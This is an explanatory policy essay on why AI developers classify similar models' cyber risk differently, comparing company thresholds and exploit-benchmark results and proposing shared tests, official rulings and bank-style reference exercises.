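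Export control rules also reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. A similar rule for AI could give regulators evidence they would otherwise struggle to get, such as internal messages about why testers stopped early. The reduction should apply only to reports made before an investigation begins, or a company could wait to see whether anyone noticed the violation.

A company can also be penalized only if it has broken a rule. Nvidia designed the A800 to comply with the law, so BIS had to change the rule. Similarly, it would be hard to prove that an AI developer had tested weakly on purpose. Proving that it had hidden a result would be easier, so a law could require developers to disclose every test they ran for a classification, including those they abandoned. But a developer could comply by running fewer tests, so the law would also have to set a minimum.

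## Why developers classify similar models differently, and how to reduce it

Two honest developers can classify similar models differently. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed its highest cyber threshold. On the same day, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1, its strongest model in cybersecurity up to then, and placed it in the lower of its two cyber tiers. The different classifications may reflect differences in the models, the companies' thresholds or their judgement.

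### Five companies' cyber thresholds

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) reports that every Forum member has a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. The companies define that risk in very different ways. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of OpenAI's framework with that of version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025. The table adds Meta, the tiers in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, and xAI's August 2025 framework.

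| Developer | Levels | What triggers each level | Numerical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | No |
| Anthropic | Tier 1, Tier 2 | Tier 1: meaningful help with known attack methods, though large operations still need people. Tier 2: complete operations without people, with new offensive capabilities and "adaptive persistence" | No |
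| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | One | Enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | No |
| Meta | Moderate or lower, high, critical | High: release could substantially contribute to much cheaper attacks, automated exploitation of serious unknown flaws, or mass fraud. Critical: development alone could do so, or release would uniquely enable such an attack and Meta can't reduce the risk | Partly: one scenario involves flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
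| xAI, August 2025 | None based on ability | The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests | Yes, but it measures refusals |

xAI has the clearest number, but it measures the safeguards. A model that answers four in every 100 dangerous requests passes, however much damage it could do if someone got past its refusals.

The companies also compare their models with different things. Meta asks whether an attack would take significantly less money or time than it would without frontier AI. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's wording doesn't specify a comparison. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that many frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available, which can make a steady rise in danger look acceptable. It adds that companies often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert.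 A model that helps a beginner write ransomware may not help a professional, so two companies could test the same model with different people and reach opposite conclusions.

Anterola and colleagues think OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly equal harm. But a model can reach High without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold, because High depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at either of the other two companies they studied.

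Specialists comparing developers' thresholds concluded that Anthropic had no cyber threshold, because it dropped an unfinished cyber category from version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. They had missed the two cyber tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework. If specialists can overlook a threshold, customers and legislators will probably struggle to find it too.

### Astra and Mythos 5.1

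The best evidence that Astra was the stronger model comes from ExploitGym, a public test built from 869 real software flaws. For each flaw, the model receives the program's source code and an input that triggers the flaw, and must use them to write an attack that reads a secret it isn't authorised to see. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.4% for Fable 5.1. Fable's filters send most cyber requests to an older model, so its score almost certainly comes from Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but no filters.

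GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 30.3%, and OpenAI never placed it at Critical, its top level. So on this test, Mythos 5.1 looks like a model that OpenAI would also have kept below that level.

A gap of 12 points is much too large to be due to chance if both companies ran all 869 tasks, but different test conditions could explain part of it. Anthropic ran the test with time limits of two and six hours, and had each model judge whether its own attacks had used the intended flaw. A longer limit or a stricter judge would have changed the scores.

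Both companies also used ExploitBench, the test of 41 known browser flaws. Astra scored 100%, while Mythos 5.1 gained full control of the program in 222 of 410 runs, or 54%. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, because Anthropic reports several scores for this test and OpenAI reports only one. On OpenAI's version with newer flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 11.5%, according to noze. That version is internal to OpenAI, so these scores don't help compare the two companies' models.

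The hardest tests are even less comparable. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, and OpenAI relied heavily on this result. Anthropic's browser test had no sandbox. Mythos 5.1 started from known crashes in Firefox and built working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, but this doesn't show whether it would have escaped a sandbox.

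Even two equally capable models could have received different labels, because the thresholds require different capabilities. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold just by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Anthropic's Tier 2 requires it to run an entire operation, develop new offensive capabilities and adapt to keep its access. A model that could break into every major browser but always lost access once defenders responded would be Critical at OpenAI and probably Tier 1 at Anthropic.

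Judgement mattered too, because neither definition is precise. OpenAI decided that two hardened systems and many weaker ones satisfied the word "many". Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2 but said it had "yet to see novel offensive capability". In one of Anthropic's tests, though, the model searched fully patched open-source programs without being told where to look, and on 17 targets it took control of what the program did next. Anthropic may reserve "novel" for new methods of attack, but another assessor could reasonably apply the word to a new flaw that the model found and exploited by itself.

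The table applies each company's top threshold to both models.

| Model | OpenAI's Critical | Anthropic's Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | Met, according to OpenAI | Unclear. It made new attacks on hardened systems and did well in long attack scenarios, but there is little public evidence about adaptive persistence |
| Mythos 5.1 | Probably not met, judging by its similarity to Sol on ExploitGym, but Anthropic's browser test was too easy to settle it | Not met, according to Anthropic |

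The long scenarios come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten and averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for Sol.

Astra's greater ability is therefore probably enough to explain the different classifications. Public evidence can't show how much the companies' thresholds and judgement also contributed, because neither company has published an assessment of the other's model against its own threshold. The most useful missing test would be to have Mythos 5.1 attack the same browser and operating system as Astra did, with the same time and tools.

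The answer may also have changed since September. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding flaws. If Anthropic's models catch up with Astra and stay in Tier 1, it will be much harder to attribute the different labels to differences in ability.

The two classifications had similar results for the public. Both companies limited their models' strongest cyber abilities to vetted users, and Anthropic added filters to Fable 5.1 even though Tier 1 was its lower category. The effects differed more inside the companies. Because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the model needed safeguards even for internal use and had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. Anthropic's tiers guide what it must prepare before a broad release. A company that classifies more strictly can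 therefore face requirements that its competitor avoids, which gives it a reason to be more lenient next time.

### Grading the frameworks

An outside group could compare the companies' documents and press the weaker ones to improve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, did this for twelve developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

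Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the AI company Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. Phrases like "may consider" also made it hard to predict what a company would do.

Stelling and colleagues then calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions, against a median of 20%. On analysing and evaluating risk, it would score only 39%, against a median of 17%. Companies that copy one another could therefore improve their governance much more than the way they set and apply thresholds, where even the best current practice is weak.

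These scores are weak evidence of whether a company classifies its models correctly. The graders checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. OpenAI could have argued from its framework's wording that Astra wasn't Critical, but it chose the stricter classification. A company with a much better framework could still make a lenient decision. The graders also based their criteria on a proposal led by one of them, so a company with a different but sensible approach might score badly.

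The results are also old for this field. Since the study appeared in December 2025, Anthropic has dropped its general commitment to pause, and Google DeepMind and Meta have issued new versions of their frameworks. A similar study of classification decisions would hide the companies' conclusions in a sample of system cards and ask independent experts to classify the models from the evidence alone. This would be harder, but it would check the companies' judgement more directly.

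### A common hazard scale

Governments could replace the companies' separate thresholds with one scale of danger. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, and would let companies set stricter ones. For cyberattacks, they would base the minimum on expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success.

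Suppose criminals attempt a certain crime 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a public model raised attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, expected harm would rise to $600 million, so the model would add $400 million. If limiting the model to vetted users cut the added harm by 90%, the model would add $40 million. A government that limited added harm to $100 million a year would allow the restricted release but not the public one.

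This would make very different thresholds comparable and would account for who can use a model, which a capability threshold leaves out. But reliable numbers are hard to find. Anterola and colleagues describe the values they use as illustrative. They start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If a model increased all cybercrime by 0.1%, the added harm could range from $100 million to $1 billion. Even if developers agreed on that 0.1% increase, uncertainty about today's damage could put the same model on either side of a $500 million limit.

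In biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Governments could still define a common threshold in words, as they do for some export categories. That would at least end the differences in wording, though companies would still disagree about what "significant" help means.

For automated AI research, they would measure the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm, which they think already fits the language used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Companies could still disagree about how to measure that rate, as Anthropic's experience with its own version shows.

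An error in a government scale would also affect every company that used it. When companies set their own thresholds, one company's mistake may be noticeable by comparison with the others. If a common scale were too lenient, that comparison would be lost, and companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient. Allowing them to keep stricter thresholds helps only if they have a reason to use them.

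### Shared tests

A common threshold wouldn't produce consistent classifications if each company tested for it differently. The Frontier Model Forum or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could maintain one set of tests and run every leading model through it.

A model's score depends on how the test is run as well as on its questions. When Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, the model completed an average of 11.80 of the 16 steps towards a full attack if it could stop at any point, and 12.61 if the software told it to keep trying when it stopped early. That difference is small, but companies may also use different tools, time limits and numbers of attempts. A shared test would have to standardize all of these or report results for several settings.

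Saturation is a more serious objection. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests first used to compare Anthropic's Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only newer tests, such as ExploitBench, showed how much better Mythos Preview was at developing attacks. The ExploitBench paper appeared in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score on the test by September. If an official test took a year to agree on, it could be useless by the time companies had to use it.

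The organisers could keep a reserve of unused tasks and replace part of the test every few months. They would also have to keep new tasks secret, which is harder when several competing companies help to write them. A government institute would have less of a conflict of interest than the Forum, which represents the companies, but it would need enough skilled staff to keep up with the companies.

### Published reasons and official rulings

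Developers could also become more consistent by treating past decisions as precedents. OpenAI's reading of "many" in the Astra decision could be one of the first. Another developer that later placed a model with similar results at a lower capability level would have to explain what was different.

Developers' published reasons for their classifications would be most useful in a common format that gives the threshold's exact wording, the strongest evidence on each side and the fact that decided the classification. A short report on a model that nearly crossed a threshold would be as valuable as one on a model that did, because together they would show where the line is.

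However, no company has to follow another's decision. Court precedents work because higher courts can correct judges who ignore them, and AI developers have nothing similar. An early mistake could also spread if everyone copied it. And the most informative details may be those companies can't publish, such as how a model exploited an unfixed flaw in a browser. They could publish those details once the flaw was fixed, but waiting wouldn't work for details about biological weapons.

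Official rulings would have more authority. Exporters can already ask a government department to classify a product, and AI developers can ask the National Security Agency about cyber abilities under the voluntary federal framework. A wider system would let a developer submit evidence on a model near any threshold and receive a decision it could rely on. If officials published a summary of the decision, other developers could use it too.

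The main objection to having officials rule on a model is that they usually couldn't decide from the documents. They would have to test the model themselves, and a slow ruling could delay a release for months. A quick ruling based on the developer's own evidence would officially endorse evidence that might not deserve it. A ruling should expire when better tools make the model more capable, or the developer could keep relying on it after it was no longer correct.

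Another problem is that requests are voluntary, so a developer that expects an unwelcome ruling has good reason not to ask for one. Requiring a ruling whenever a model reaches a set score on a shared test would solve this, but it would also mean more work for officials and more delay for harmless models.

### What bank regulators did

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem and found a way to measure it. Banks must hold capital, which is money from shareholders and other investors that can absorb losses, and they must hold more of it for riskier assets. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate some of these risks with their own mathematical models. A bank whose risk estimates are lower can hold less capital and usually make higher returns, so regulators wanted to know whether low estimates came from safe assets or from models that underestimated risk.

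In January 2013, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators and central banks from many countries, published the results of a test in which 15 large banks assessed the same hypothetical trading portfolios. Because the portfolios were identical, any differences in the results had to come from the banks' models or their regulators' rules. For a diversified portfolio, the most cautious bank's capital requirement was more than twice the least cautious bank's.

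In a second exercise that year, 32 banks assessed the same borrowers. They largely agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. The effect on a 10% capital ratio was less than one percentage point for most banks, but as much as two for some outliers. The Committee also studied the banks' actual assets and estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in their risk figures came from differences in what they owned. Later in 2013, it repeated the trading exercise with more complex portfolios and found that the banks' results generally varied more.

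AI developers could do the same with reference models. A government institute would hold perhaps ten fixed models, ranging from clearly harmless to close to a threshold. Each developer would classify all of them without seeing the others' answers. Three rounds would separate the causes of disagreement.

| Round | What every developer receives | What could still cause disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same models | Thresholds, tests and judgement |
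| 2 | The same models and one common threshold | Tests and judgement |
| 3 | The same threshold and one file of test results for each model | Judgement |

Suppose pairs of developers disagreed about 30% of the models in round 1, 18% in round 2 and 6% in round 3. Roughly 12 points of the disagreement would come from different thresholds, another 12 from different tests and 6 from judgement. The split would be approximate, because a vague threshold also leaves more to judgement. But regulators could use it to decide whether to work first on common wording or common tests.

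The order in which developers ranked the models would also help explain why they disagreed. If two developers ranked all ten the same way, but one placed four above the threshold and the other placed only one, their tests would probably be adequate and they would need to agree on where to set the threshold. If their rankings differed, moving the threshold wouldn't solve the problem.

Reference models are harder to share than imaginary portfolios. A model close to a dangerous threshold would be a target for thieves, and its owner might not want competitors to study it. The institute could keep the weights and let developers run their tests on its computers. It could also use models whose weights are already public, but these are weaker than the best private ones. Developers might all place them below the highest thresholds and so appear more consistent than they are.

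Another obstacle is that repeating expert exercises and uplift trials on ten models would take a great deal of specialists' time. Round 3 would take by far the least time, because it needs no access to the models, only files of evidence with the developers' names and conclusions removed. An institute could therefore begin with Round 3, using existing system cards.

The developers would also know that they were taking part in an exercise. With no launch or revenue at stake, a company might classify the reference models more strictly than its own. Banks could similarly look careful on portfolios that earned them nothing. Regulators could check for this by adding a disguised file based on one of the company's past decisions and seeing whether the company reached the same answer.

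Measuring the differences didn't remove them. European regulators now repeat such comparisons every year, and in 2017 the Basel Committee agreed to limit how far a bank's own models can lower its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital it needs. Once the limit fully applies, that total can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank has to use €72.5 billion.

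An AI floor would require minimum safeguards for any model above a set score on a shared test, even if its developer classified it as below the threshold. This would limit the damage from a lenient decision without requiring everyone to agree on the classification. Banks objected that a standard formula can treat safe assets as risky, and AI developers could fairly make the same complaint about a single test score. The floor would also need frequent revision as models approached the maximum score on existing tests.
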